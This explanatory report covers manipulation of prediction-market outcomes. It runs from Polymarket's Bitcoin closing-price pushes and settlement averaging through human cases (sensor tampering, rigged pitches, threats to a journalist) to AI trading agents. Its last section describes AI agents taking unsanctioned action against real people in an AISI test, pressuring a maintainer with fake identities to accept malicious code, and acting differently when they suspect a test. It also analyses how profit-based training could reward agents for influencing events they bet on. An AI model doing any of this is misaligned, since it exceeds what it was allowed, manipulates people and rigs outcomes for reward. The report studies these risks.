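Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts settled on the same oracle, so Dai and colleagues used them to test whether a longer window discourages attempts to push the price. Between October and February, the fifteen-minute contract raised order flow in the last ten seconds by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on price movements and no reversal. In their model, a longer window helps because it gives Bitcoin more time to move away from its opening price, so fewer windows end with the price close enough to the opening for a push to change the outcome.

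The model doesn't explain why pushes were also rare when a fifteen-minute contract did end near even. In 229 such cases, closing order flow was only about 27% higher than in other fifteen-minute windows, and the reversal was no larger. A trader with ten seconds left and an even chance of winning has much the same incentive in a fifteen-minute contract as in a five-minute one.

Results from after February also suggest that the longer window gave only limited protection. Every third five-minute contract closes at the same moment as a fifteen-minute one. In 132 of these shared closes, the fifteen-minute contract was near even and the five-minute contract wasn't. In those cases, closing order flow was about three times as high as when neither was near even, and more of the price movement reversed. Traders had apparently begun trying to influence the outcome of fifteen-minute contracts too. They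 may have learned the technique on the five-minute contracts, where they had three times as many chances to practise.

### Settling on an average price

Bloomberg reported the study's first version on July 15, 2026, and Polymarket announced a new settlement rule on July 30. It settled the five-minute contract on a 30-second average price from August 7 and on a 60-second average from August 14. Trading that changes the price only for the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price by one sixth as much as before.

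To have the same effect, a trader must move the price six times as far in those ten seconds. If price impact grows in proportion to the size of the purchase, the trader must buy six times as much Bitcoin and loses six times as much per dollar on resale, so the push costs 36 times as much. In the earlier example with a loss of 5 basis points, the cost rises from $850 to $30,600, and the break-even position rises from 3,542 contracts to 127,500, which is more than the total number of contracts traded in the median window.

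Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the switch with the 79 days from August 14 to October 31.

| | May 20 to August 6 | August 14 to October 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in closing order flow since 2025 | 30% | 13% |
| Near-certain side loses, normal windows | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Near-certain side loses, large burst against it | 27.1% | 2.5% |
| Gains of the 921 wallets in manipulated windows | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

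About 6% of windows still contained a burst that met the original definition, down from 10%, but these bursts no longer helped the side they favoured. The price reversal also disappeared. Ordinary trading can evidently produce bursts this large, so some of the pre-switch windows that the researchers labelled manipulated were probably not manipulated.

The fall from $7.4 million to $8,000 is weaker evidence that averaging works than the change in how often near-certain sides lost. The researchers chose the 921 wallets for their gains before August, so any part of those gains that came from luck would have vanished anyway. Only 323 of the wallets traded after the switch. The change in how often near-certain sides lost doesn't depend on which wallets the researchers chose.

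The comparison can't fully separate the effect of the new rule from that of the publicity, which may have scared off some manipulators. It also can't rule out hedging, because averaging leaves market makers with little to hedge in the final seconds. But if the rule had made no difference, the pushes that still took place should have kept deciding outcomes, and they didn't.

Manipulators could have responded by spreading their purchases over the whole minute. Some order flow moved earlier, but it wasn't concentrated in near-even windows, where it would have helped manipulators most. The windows with the largest net order flow over the final minute transferred no more money between traders than other windows. Averaging works here because pushing the price costs more than traders can gain from the positions they can build, so a trader with a large enough position could still profit from doing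 it.

### What the study shows about position size

Dai and colleagues measure how decisive and how cheap a push is, but not how the size of a trader's position affects the decision to push. In their model, every trader holds one contract. They find more pushing when the outcome is close and when Bitcoin trading is thin, as the break-even rule predicts, but they don't test whether wallets with larger positions are more likely to push. The manipulators' average position was in the same direction as the burst, but this is partly because the sample selects winners, and bursts tended to win.

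When a five-minute and a fifteen-minute contract closed together and both were near even, a single push could win both. In those windows, closing order flow relative to earlier in the window was about 48 times as high as when only a five-minute contract settled and it wasn't near even. The increase was larger than the combined effect of each contract being near even separately. This indirect evidence suggests that a larger prize attracts larger pushes, but it comes from only 11 windows.

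Direct evidence comes from an older market, corn futures. Onur and Reiffen (2018), in *The Effect of Settlement Rules on the Incentive to Bang the Close*, used confidential CFTC records that match each trader's position to their trades. Until June 25, 2012, the Chicago Board of Trade set the daily settlement price from trades made on its trading floor in the last minute of trading. That price determined how much cash traders had to add to their margin or could take back, so someone with a large long position gained from raising it.

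That last minute accounted for about 12% of the day's floor trading, although the trading day lasted 225 minutes. It accounted for about 4.5% of electronic trading, which didn't affect the settlement price. When the exchange began counting electronic trades toward the settlement price too, floor trading in the last minute fell sharply, while electronic trading in that minute barely changed.

Onur and Reiffen also found that the larger a trader's existing long position, the more likely the trader was to be buying on the floor in that minute. Their data supported their model's prediction that traders with long positions would pay more on the floor than they would have paid electronically. The first finding alone could mean only that traders who had been buying corn kept buying it, but a trader who simply wanted more corn would have chosen the cheaper market.

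### Which other events resemble Bitcoin's closing price

The Bitcoin contracts were unusually easy to influence. A trader could act alone from a computer, reverse the action within seconds and try again five minutes later, without needing a referee to take a bribe or an official to resign. The study therefore shows that some people will influence an outcome when they can do so easily and repeatedly, but its results can't be used to predict how many would fix a match or delay a project. The 821 wallets were also only 0.3% of those that traded, and their owners chose to trade in this market.

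The results apply most directly to other contracts that settle on a market price at a single moment. Kalshi began listing fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver in August 2026. How exposed such contracts are depends on how they measure the final price and how much money it takes to move the market. The exchange operator CME Group already settles its hourly event contracts on an average over the last 30 or 60 seconds.

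Averaging can also protect contracts on outcomes other than prices, if the outcome is a quantity that can be measured many times. A contract on a city's temperature could use the average of several gauges, which would reduce the effect of tampering with one. Averaging protects less when the people who supply the readings hold positions themselves. LIBOR, once a leading benchmark for interest rates, relied on a survey of several banks, and Onur and Reiffen cite evidence that some of them shaded their answers to benefit their own positions. Averaging can't protect a contract on whether an official will resign, because the event happens once and one person decides it.

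## Recorded cases of bettors acting on events, and how rare they are

Recorded cases of people acting on an event they had bet on range from a $119 bet on the temperature in Paris to a bombing in Germany. In most of them, one person could easily influence the event, and long shots or options gave the bettor a large stake in the outcome for little money. Nobody knows how many other cases escaped notice, so the recorded ones don't show how common this behaviour is.

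### A temperature sensor in Paris

Polymarket runs daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris. Until April 19, 2026, it settled them on readings from one weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. On the evenings of April 6 and April 15, those readings jumped by 4°C and 5°C, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). On the second evening, the reading had peaked at 18.8°C and fallen to 16.9°C before it rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes.

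NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader bet $119 and made a profit of $21,398. Those figures imply about 21,500 contracts at roughly half a cent each, and a payout about 181 times the amount bet. Insurance Journal describes the bet as one that 18°C would not be the day's highest temperature, while *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) describes it as a bet on 22°C. Either bet would have looked very unlikely to win once the day's peak seemed to have passed, which would explain the low price.

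Reports also differ on the winnings from the first jump. Kennedy and colleagues give $14,000, while Mealha, in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*, gives almost €30,000. Mealha also dates the second jump to April 19, but the station's data show it on April 15. Mealha may have confused the jump with Polymarket's switch to a sensor at another airport, which happened on April 19.

The evidence of tampering is fairly strong. The French weather service, Météo-France, told DL News that it had filed a police complaint because of physical findings on an instrument and odd data. No other station in the area recorded the second jump, according to an analysis that NPR cites. The evidence against the trader is weaker. The bet was 20 times the trader's usual size, and the trader later deleted the account, but someone who had noticed the first jump could have bet on another without touching the sensor.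 Late-April reports describe an open police inquiry and mention no arrest or charge.

Pilots and air traffic controllers rely on the same station for take-offs and landings, so false readings could endanger passengers. A trader who cares only about profit would ignore that danger unless it increased the expected punishment.

### Athletes and bets on their own play

Jontay Porter, a basketball player for the Toronto Raptors, left two games early, one in January and one in March 2024, so that gamblers he had tipped off could win bets that he would score less than expected, according to Associated Press' *Second gambler admits trying to cash in on scheme* (2024). The National Basketball Association (NBA) banned him for life that April, Rogelberg reported in *The NBA just issued its first gambling ban in 70 years* (2024). In July he pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy and told the judge he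 had wanted to escape gambling debts, according to Field Level Media's *Jontay Porter pleads guilty in gambling scandal* (2024). Porter was still awaiting sentencing in January 2026, when one of the bettors received a two-year sentence, Field Level Media reported.

The NBA's investigation found that one bettor had put $80,000 on Porter to underperform in the March game, for a possible gain of $1.1 million. A betting company became suspicious and blocked much of the payout, according to ABC News' *Man pleads guilty in betting scheme that ensnared ex-NBA player Jontay Porter*. The size of the bet probably helped expose it, because few people bet that much on a minor player's statistics. Larger positions also attract more attention in Nechepurenko's model.

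In November 2025, federal prosecutors charged Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, two pitchers for the Cleveland Guardians, with conspiring to rig individual pitches for gamblers. Prosecutors say the scheme earned gamblers at least $460,000. Both pitchers have pleaded not guilty, and the case is still before a jury. On December 3, 2026, the jury told the judge it had reached an impasse, and the judge asked jurors to resume on December 7, according to Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Jury in betting trial of Guardians' pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz* (2026).

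Gamblers can bet on the speed of a single pitch, or on whether it will miss the strike zone. A pitcher can control either one alone, usually without much effect on the game. *Two Current Major League Baseball Players Charged in Sports Betting* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2025) alleges that bettors agreed to pay bribes for two pitches by Ortiz, one of the players charged. The bribes totalled $10,000 for one pitch and $14,000 for the other, split equally between the two players. The bettors allegedly won at least $60,000 on the two pitches, so the agreed bribes were at most 40% of their winnings.

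Ortiz's alleged share was $12,000, and his salary that season was $782,600. Even if he risked losing only one year's pay, the deal would have been worth taking only if the chance of getting caught was below about 1.5%. Anyone who accepted such terms must have thought detection very unlikely or not compared the amounts. Purdum (2026) reported in *Witness* that, according to a witness at the trial, the inside information on Clase's pitches stopped when a betting scandal involving another player's interpreter increased scrutiny. If so, fear of detection stopped the tips even though the pitches were as easy to rig as before.

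One bettor allegedly included Clase's pitches in parlays, which are bets that pay only if several results all happen. Defector's *Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz indicted for elaborate pitch rigging scheme* reports that the indictment records one failure, when a batter swung at a pitch in the dirt.

Parlays pay more than ordinary bets, but they don't necessarily make rigging more valuable. Suppose a gambler bets $1,000 at fair odds on a parlay of three independent results, each with a 50% chance. The parlay pays $8,000, compared with $2,000 for an ordinary bet on one of them. Rigging one result raises the parlay's chance of winning from 12.5% to 25%, which adds $1,000 to the expected payout. Rigging the ordinary bet adds the same amount, by raising its chance from 50% to 100%. A parlay makes rigging more valuable only if one action affects several of the results. The $80,000 parlay on Porter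 fits this description, because leaving a game early holds down all of a player's totals.

### The Dortmund bus bombing

On April 11, 2017, three bombs exploded beside the team bus of Borussia Dortmund, a publicly traded German football club, injuring a player and a police officer. The bomber had borrowed tens of thousands of euros and bought put options on the club's shares. He hoped the attack would make the share price collapse, but it didn't. In November 2018, a German court convicted him of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

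A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price falls. Suppose a share costs €5 and an option to sell it at €5 costs €0.25. A trader with €25,000 can then buy options on 100,000 shares. If the share price halves, the options are worth €250,000, for a profit of €225,000. Selling €25,000 worth of shares short would earn only €12,500 from the same fall. Options have built-in leverage, much like a low-priced event contract, and the bomber also used borrowed money.

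### Threats over a news report

Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of the Times of Israel, reported on March 10, 2026 that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Jerusalem. Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day that did not count intercepted missiles. People who had bet "no" needed the explosion to have come from interception debris, and some of them asked Fabian to say that it had.

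*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes how the requests soon became threats. A journalist at another outlet told Fabian that an acquaintance had offered to share his winnings if the journalist got the report changed. Someone calling himself Haim said that he and others would lose $900,000 and would spend at least as much to "finish" Fabian. Fabian left the report unchanged and went to the police, who opened an investigation. Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved. According to Calcalist, the threats stopped after Fabian published his story.

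Traders bet most of the money after the explosion. About $200,000 was at stake at the end of March 10, and traders bet another $7 million during the dispute, according to the Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026). One trader stood to win $1.6 million from "yes", and two others about $400,000 each from "no". It was too late to affect the event itself, but traders could still try to get Fabian's report of it changed. The report didn't settle the contract automatically. Holders of a certain cryptocurrency token vote on disputed Polymarket contracts, and a revised article would have given them a reason to vote "no".

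Fabian told the Washington Post that he had considered giving in because the detail didn't really matter. He refused partly because he expected people to make more demands once they knew that threats worked. His case shows why a settlement source can be easy to influence. Hardly anyone outside the market cared whether a harmless explosion came from a warhead or from debris, so changing the report would have done him little harm in the short term, while traders had hundreds of thousands of dollars at stake.

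### Cheap influence or large positions

| Case | Outlay | Possible gain | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris temperature, April 15, 2026 | $119 | $21,398 | Suspected tampering with a sensor | Bet paid; police inquiry, no reported charge |
| Jontay Porter, March 2024 | $80,000 | $1.1 million | Left a game early | Much of the payout blocked; guilty pleas |
| Luis Ortiz's two pitches, June 2025 | At least $15,000 | At least $60,000 | Allegedly missed the strike zone on purpose | Bets allegedly won; charges denied, jury still out |
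| Dortmund, April 2017 | Tens of thousands of euros, borrowed | Many times the outlay | Bombed a bus | Share price didn't collapse; conviction |
| Emanuel Fabian, March 2026 | Unknown | Avoiding a claimed $900,000 loss | Threats and offers of money | Report unchanged; police inquiry, no reported charge |

Ease of influence seems to have mattered more than position size in Paris and in the two sports cases, where one person could decide the result in minutes and the sums were small compared with what hedge funds or large companies trade. The Bitcoin traders described earlier also held fairly small positions in contracts that were easy to influence. Dortmund is the exception, because the attack carried an enormous risk of punishment and the bomber needed options and a loan to make the possible gain look worth it.

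Because a long shot is priced low, a trader can make a large gain on it with little capital. If the Paris contracts had cost $0.50 each, $119 would have bought 238 of them, and making the event certain would have added $119 to their value. Few people would tamper with an airport's equipment for that. To gain $21,398 at that price, the trader would have needed to put up $21,398 instead of the $119 that was enough at half a cent.

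The cases are weaker evidence on whether a large position tempts people who would otherwise leave an event alone. Porter and the Dortmund bomber planned the action first, and then they or their associates placed bets to profit from it. Prosecutors describe the same order in the baseball case. Only the threats to Fabian clearly resemble the worrying alternative, in which people who already hold contracts and expect to lose start looking for something they can change. Even there, some of the people making threats may have bought contracts during the dispute because they thought they could get the report changed.

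### Hanson's argument that sabotage is rare

In *Market Sabotage is Rare*, Hanson argues that traders almost never sabotage a company to profit from their positions, for example by selling its shares short and then burning down its factory or poisoning its product. Such sabotage would be common in stock markets if large positions often led people to cause harm. Hanson describes two failed attempts. In 2002, a systems administrator at the brokerage PaineWebber bought put options and planted destructive code in the firm's computers, but he lost money and investigators caught him. In 2010, someone who had shorted a medium-sized European company's shares poisoned its chief executive. The executive survived, and the poisoner was caught. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks looked for trades by people who had known about them in advance and found none.

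The closest case to successful sabotage that Hanson found was hackers who sold a company's stock and then attacked the company with ransomware or stole its data. He also mentions people who burned buildings or hurt others after insuring them. Ordinary insurance gives an owner little reason to burn a building, since the payout only replaces what the fire destroys. But an owner who has insured a building for more than it is worth to them gains from a fire, just as a trader gains from an event when their contracts pay more than they lose elsewhere because of it.

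Hanson concludes that successful sabotage seems to require someone who trades with their own money, does the harm personally and feels safe from detection. He expects sabotage to be even rarer in prediction markets, where less money is usually at stake, except when an event is far easier to influence than a company's share price.

The exception covers a lot of what people now bet on, including single pitches and temperature readings. The total money in a market is a poor guide to what one person can earn by interfering. If sabotage cuts a company's share price by 10%, a trader who has sold $1,000 of its stock short gains $100. A trader who spends $1,000 on event contracts at $0.05 and makes the event happen gains $19,000. The two Paris temperature contracts attracted only about $1.4 million in bets combined, but the trader still won more than $21,000 on one of them.

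Sports betting may be a better comparison than company sabotage. A commenter on Hanson's post said the history of horse poisonings would be more relevant than that of poisoned executives. Sports betting has always involved outcomes that one bribed or injured participant can decide, and prediction markets now offer many such contracts.

Trading volume in Kalshi's climate and weather contracts grew by 500% in a year and was on pace for $1.1 billion annually, according to Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*. People have very little control over the weather, as Gil notes, but they can tamper with a thermometer. Paddison (2026), in *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets*, reports on contracts where one person can easily cause the event by starting a fire. As volume grows, a trader can usually buy more contracts before the price moves, but growth may also bring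 more people who watch for cheating. Traders and amateur weather watchers were among the first to question the Paris readings.

### Why detected cases can't give a rate

The number of detected cases equals the number of opportunities, multiplied by the share of people who act on them and the share of those who get caught. Only the number of detected cases is known, and the other three figures have to be guessed, so the detected cases alone don't show how rare the behavior is. Suppose 10,000 traders could have profited by influencing an event and investigators found five who did. If half of all offenders get caught, there were ten offenders, or 0.1% of the traders. If 1% get caught, there were 500, or 5%.

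The share of people caught also varies greatly with the kind of interference. Police investigate a burned factory or a poisoned executive whether or not anyone suspects a trader, so Hanson's failure to find many such cases is decent evidence that violent sabotage for trading profit is rare. A pitch deliberately thrown in the dirt looks like any other bad pitch, and nobody investigates it unless the betting looks strange. The lack of known cases is therefore much weaker evidence that small, deniable actions like this are rare.

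Even in a single case, the number of games alleged to be rigged can change a great deal as investigators look further. The first indictment of Clase cited nine games. A later filing by Ortiz's lawyer said Clase was accused of rigging pitches in 48 games, according to Field Level Media's *Emmanuel Clase’s pitch-rigging more frequent than believed* (2026). Both figures are allegations, but if the second is right, the original charges left out most of the rigged games.

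The way cases are detected also distorts comparisons between them. Betting companies notice large and unusual bets, so the list probably overrepresents big positions. The Paris readings attracted attention because they jumped 5°C in 12 minutes while neighbouring stations recorded nothing unusual, and a smaller change might have passed for ordinary weather. The list is therefore little help in judging whether people who bet modestly and influence events modestly are common or almost nonexistent.

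Researchers could better estimate how often bettors interfere with events by checking every contract of one kind. For example, they could compare every temperature reading that settled a contract over a year with readings from nearby stations. They would then know the total number of contracts, which they need to calculate a rate and can't get from a list of scandals. The result would be a minimum, because they would still miss changes too small to stand out from normal differences between stations.

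## AI agents that trade for profit

AI agents already trade on prediction markets and in cryptocurrencies with real money, and most of them lose money. The agents in the main prediction-market trials could trade and search the web but couldn't influence events, so the trials don't show what a better-equipped agent would do. Training or selection on live profit can teach a model to influence outcomes, but training on questions that have already settled can't, because nothing the model does changes the answer.

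### What trading agents have done

A trading agent is usually a language model attached to a program that calls it every few minutes, shows it current prices and its own positions, and sends its orders to an exchange. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026, and instructed them to act as autonomous traders and maximise their profit. All six lost money, from 16.0% for GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were on the weather, so the trial mostly tested weather forecasting. In the last month the models also traded on Polymarket, where they could choose from all the exchange's markets. They lost an average of 1.1% there, though one of them never made a trade.

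On Kalshi the agents could trade, search the web and keep notes, and on Polymarket they could also search for contracts. They couldn't send messages, run code or move money out of their accounts, so they had no way to influence the events they bet on. Zhang and colleagues describe real markets as a ground truth that "cannot be gamed". That was true here because of the agents' limited tools, but an agent with an email account might be able to influence an event it had bet on.

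However, the agents could have held positions large enough to make influencing an event worthwhile. They could spend up to 15% of their account on one market and couldn't borrow. At $0.05 a contract, $1,500 buys 30,000 contracts, which is the break-even position in the earlier example, where a $15,000 action raises an event's chance by 50 percentage points.

Later trials have mostly replayed recorded markets. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) collected search results every two days for 150 Kalshi and Polymarket questions, starting on September 14, 2026. It showed the results to models in their original order after the events were over, so nothing the models did could change an outcome. All four models in the main comparison forecast less accurately than the market, with final Brier scores between 0.217 and 0.244 against the market's 0.176. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also traded, with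 up to $1 to bet at each step. It lost 5.4 cents per dollar, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 26 cents to a gain of about 19, so the loss may have been due to chance.

Agents have done no better in other replays and simulations. In *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026), a small, older model told to maximise profit on four recorded Kalshi events lost 2.8%. An agent that traded at random lost only 0.1%, mainly because it traded less. *LiveOption* (2026) tested agents on stock options and found that typical returns were negative in every task.

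In the largest trial, 3,505 agents traded their users' real cryptocurrency in a market of 12 tokens for 21 days in February and March 2026. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median agent finished with about half of what it started with and that 16% made a profit. The rules periodically eliminated the weakest token. If the organisers judged weakness by price or trading, agents could have kept a token in the market by buying it, which would count as influencing the outcome. At one point 1,544 agents bought the same token within an hour. But the agents were all copies of one model looking at similar information, so they could easily have done this without planning to affect the result.

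These trials provide no example of an AI agent influencing an event it had bet on. This is weak evidence about what agents would do if they could, because most of the trials made such influence impossible.

### Settled questions and live profit

Developers usually train forecasting models on past events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model on 10,000 settled Polymarket questions, using news headlines from before a chosen date. The model stated a probability and received its Brier score, with the sign reversed, as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned higher rewards.

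Suppose the model could also email the official whose decision settled the question. The official decided months ago, so the email can't change the answer. Attempts with an email earn no more than attempts without one, so training gives the model no reason to send more.

If the outcome is still undecided, the same email might raise the chance of the event from 5% to 55%. A trading agent with 10,000 contracts would earn $5,000 more on average by sending it. Training on profit would therefore make such emails more common, even if the agent didn't understand why they were profitable.

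Later projects gave forecasting models more freedom but still used settled questions. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, let their system retrieve news articles from a stored collection. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, had a model run its own web searches on more than 2,100 settled Polymarket questions. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a model to search and forecast at several dates before each event. In each project, the model could improve its score only by finding better evidence or judging it better.

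A model can also cheat on settled questions by looking up the answers. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after settlement, the results nearly revealed the outcome for up to 92% of the questions they tested, even with filters meant to exclude later pages. A model trained on such searches may learn to find answers instead of forecasting. A model with access to the file of recorded answers could also edit it, which would be tampering with the settlement source.

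Some developers train models on forecasting questions that have not yet been resolved. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 500 questions each evening about events due to settle the next day. The system saved four attempts at each question and calculated the rewards once the outcomes were known. A model that changed an outcome overnight could therefore have earned a higher reward. However, the models could only search the web, and the reward was the Brier score, which gives an honest forecaster little reason to make an unlikely event happen. If a developer replaced the Brier score with trading profit and let the models contact people, the same method could teach them to influence events.

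*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a training method that avoids this problem. Its training questions settled only after training had finished, and its rewards came from a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the work. Because the grades came before the events, they couldn't depend on the outcomes or reward the model for changing them.

*The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 project that fine-tuned a language model directly on trading rewards. Influencing events can increase a model's profit during this kind of training if the profit comes from live markets, but not if the developer calculates it by replaying old prices.

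Selecting among versions of an AI system can reward influence even where ordinary training doesn't. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) studies learning systems that could do better by changing the people or data they encounter. It calls an incentive hidden if the system doesn't act on it. The system can start acting on a hidden incentive when developers change the training method, such as by switching to population-based training, in which they run many versions of a system and replace the weaker ones with copies of the stronger.

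Zhang and colleagues say their trial creates natural selection, because accurate models profit and inaccurate ones lose money. But profit alone doesn't show whether an agent predicted an event well or caused it. An agent that spent $1,500 on contracts at $0.05 and then made the event happen would gain $28,500, or 285% of its $10,000 account, and would beat six models that all lost money.

An agent can also learn from profit without training. The Prediction Arena agents regularly received a summary of their recent wins and losses, including winning patterns to repeat. If an agent had influenced an event and won its bet, such a summary could encourage it to influence events again.

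### How rescaling rewards changes the incentive

A trader's gain from influence grows with its position, but the training process may not preserve that relationship. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), has a model make several attempts at the same task. It then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

(the attempt's reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

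A positive advantage makes the choices in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Multiplying every reward by 100 has no effect because of the division.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at trading a $0.05 contract on an event that won't happen unless someone intervenes. In one attempt, the model spends $1,500 to make the event happen. In the table, the model holds the same number of contracts in all four attempts.

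| Contracts | Profit without acting | Profit from acting | Profit from acting, minus group average | Advantage after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −$50 | −$550 | −$375 | −1.73 |
| 10,000 | −$500 | $8,000 | $6,375 | 1.73 |
| 100,000 | −$5,000 | $93,500 | $73,875 | 1.73 |

Influencing the event is still profitable only above a minimum position, here 1,500 contracts. Above that size, training encourages influence just as strongly when a position earns a few hundred dollars as when a larger one earns tens of thousands.

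Size matters again if the model chooses its own position. Suppose that two attempts hold 10,000 contracts and don't influence the event, a third holds 10,000 and does, and a fourth holds 100,000 and does. The fourth attempt has an advantage of 1.73. The third has an advantage of −0.43, even though it made $8,000, because the fourth made so much more. Training then favours influencing the event with a large position over influencing it with a small one.

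Forecasting researchers have dropped the division for a different reason. Turtel and colleagues found that it made their model overconfident. With the division, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. Ye and colleagues derive the cause. If outcome k has probability q(k), and σ(k) is the standard deviation of the model's scores when k happens, the division pushes the model towards probabilities proportional to

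q(k)/σ(k).

For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, this formula squares the odds if the model's attempts are all close to the true probability. It pushes a model that should report 70% towards about 84%. The exaggeration also increases the model's incentive to make the event happen after it reports. If the model reports probability r, it gains 2r − 1 by turning a "no" into a "yes", and this gain rises from 0.40 to 0.69.

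Developers who train on profit may still want the division, because trading profit has no natural limit and, as Turtel and colleagues note, training without the division is more sensitive to extreme rewards. They add that the Brier score reduces this problem by keeping every reward within fixed limits. *Future-as-Label* (2026) used the logarithmic score but limited it by keeping probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, so changing an outcome could improve the score by at most 6.9 points.

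Removing the division wouldn't fully restore the link to dollars either. Turtel and colleagues used an optimiser that adjusts for the typical size of recent updates, and they capped the size of each update, so making every position 100 times larger would barely change training. A single position 100 times larger than the others would still count for more, up to the cap.

Rescaling doesn't affect an agent that has only been instructed to make money, because that agent sees its account in dollars. The few experiments that vary the stake have tried to measure whether larger sums make such an agent more willing to cheat.

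### From holding a position to influencing the event

An agent has to notice that it can influence an event before it can do so deliberately. The instructions in Prediction Arena described two ways to profit, holding a good bet until settlement and trading on price movements. They directed the agents to calculate probabilities from data and didn't mention changing those probabilities. But an agent can discover the opportunity through ordinary research. Tao and colleagues' search plan includes a query for the rule and source that will settle each question, and someone would need the same information to tamper with that source.

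The agent then has to estimate how much it could change the event's probability. If the event depends on people, persuasion studies give some idea. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more gradual approach on 3,160 people, using a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over eight weeks, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

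None of these systems held a trading position, and changing an opinion doesn't always change an event, since an official may become more open to resigning and still stay in office. But the results suggest that an agent would do better to target one person's decision than an election, because one open conversation might change a single decision, while changing an election would take a very large number of them.

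An agent could easily overestimate its influence. The models in ForecastGym were only about half as good as the market at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and predicting the effect of one's own action may be no easier. An agent with 100,000 contracts might spend $15,000 on an action that it expects to raise the event's chance by 50 points, for an average gain of $35,000. If the action raises the chance by only 10 points, the agent loses an average of $5,000. Such misjudgements make influence less profitable, but the official still faces the pressure.

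The agent also has to weigh the effort of acting and the risk of being caught. Sending messages takes a language model little compute, so the main deterrent is likely to be the expected punishment. That punishment usually falls on the agent's owner, and it affects training only if the developer subtracts it from the reward. Even then, a rare punishment may never occur during training. If each act of influence carries a 1% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected fine is $10,000 per act. But there is a 61% chance that 50 such acts all go unpunished, in which case the model would learn that influence carries no penalty.

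An incident in July 2026 shows that a model may pressure a real person without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running cybersecurity tests when agents took what its *Incident Report* calls sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Willison's *Incident Report* (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which counts 19 such actions across 122 test attempts between July 25 and 28.

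Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake online identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer noticed the code was malicious and refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused harm.

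The agents had no trading positions. They were working on hacking challenges under unusually permissive conditions. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and hadn't told them not to use it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. AISI initially didn't know how far the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

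AISI later replayed the scenario (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. So even if a trading agent says it would be wrong to influence an event, a developer can't rely on it not to do so. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so they might behave differently outside one.

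A maintainer's decision to accept code resembles the decisions that settle many event contracts, because one person makes it and a stranger can contact that person. The agent was willing to apply pressure under those conditions but failed, so the incident is stronger evidence of willingness than of ability.

An agent that can influence an event does best by choosing its position and its action together, because each makes the other more valuable. Current agents don't seem to choose their positions this carefully. Barton and colleagues studied a second group of agents, which traded perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price and never expire. Most of these agents used pretend money. Their median leverage was five times in both calm and volatile markets, and leverage depended mainly on settings that users had chosen. Some agents calculated how far the price could move before they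 lost their deposit, but this didn't affect the size of their positions.

A user who picks a high leverage setting can unintentionally give the agent an incentive to influence an event. Developers may also let separate software choose positions, since *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) found in a small replay that better rules for selecting and sizing trades improved results with the same forecaster. The model might then receive information about its potential gain only after the software has bought the contracts.

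### Would training on profit lead to influence?

Chen and colleagues argue that a market's payout rule is the reward its agents learn from. An event contract pays the same whether the holder predicted the event or caused it, so an agent that learns from payouts has a reason to do either. They also warn that an operator that both trades and decides the outcome can undermine honest settlement by maximising its total reward.

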